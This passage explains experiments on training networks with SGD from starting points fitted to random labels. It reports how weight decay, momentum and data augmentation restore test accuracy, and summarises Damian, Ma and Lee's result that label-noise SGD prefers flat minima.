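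They did this for four architectures and four image data sets, with five runs per setting. Plain SGD, without momentum, weight decay or data augmentation, still reached about 100% training accuracy about as fast as from a random start, but accuracy on new images was up to 40 percentage points lower. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

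| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Data augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Data augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Any one of the three additions repaired most of the damage, and any two repaired nearly all of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters more than SGD's implicit bias. However, momentum of 0.9 makes the effective learning rate about ten times larger, so its benefit may come from larger steps and stronger noise. Liu and colleagues note that an unusually large learning rate might also let plain SGD escape the bad initialisation, but they deliberately used standard schedules.

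They also measured how far the weights moved, relative to the length of the final weights. With plain SGD this ratio was 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the bad one, so SGD found a perfect fit close to where it began. With all three additions, the ratio from the bad start was 12.4. This requires starting weights at least 11 times as long as the final ones, so the ratio mostly reflects the weights shrinking.

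A network that has memorised random labels starts with a high loss on the correct ones, yet SGD went on to fit the correctly labelled training data perfectly in nearly every setting. Memorising random labels is therefore not enough to stop SGD from reaching a low training loss, although SGD can fail to overcome other bad starting points, such as Joudaki and colleagues' cloned neurons.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, reused this procedure with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The resulting network fitted the correct labels perfectly but classified only 48% of new images correctly. They trained a second network from a random start by full-batch gradient descent, without augmentation or weight decay, and it reached 76%. They then continued training from both solutions.

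Ordinary minibatch SGD would have stayed at both starting points, because its noise vanishes at zero loss. Damian and colleagues instead flipped labels at random with probability 0.2 during training. A wrong label gives an example a nonzero gradient even when the network fits the correct one, so the noise persists. They prove that this kind of noise makes SGD optimise the training loss plus a penalty on curvature, whose strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. With label noise, the network that started at 76% accuracy matched ordinary SGD, and the one that started at 48% came within one percentage point.
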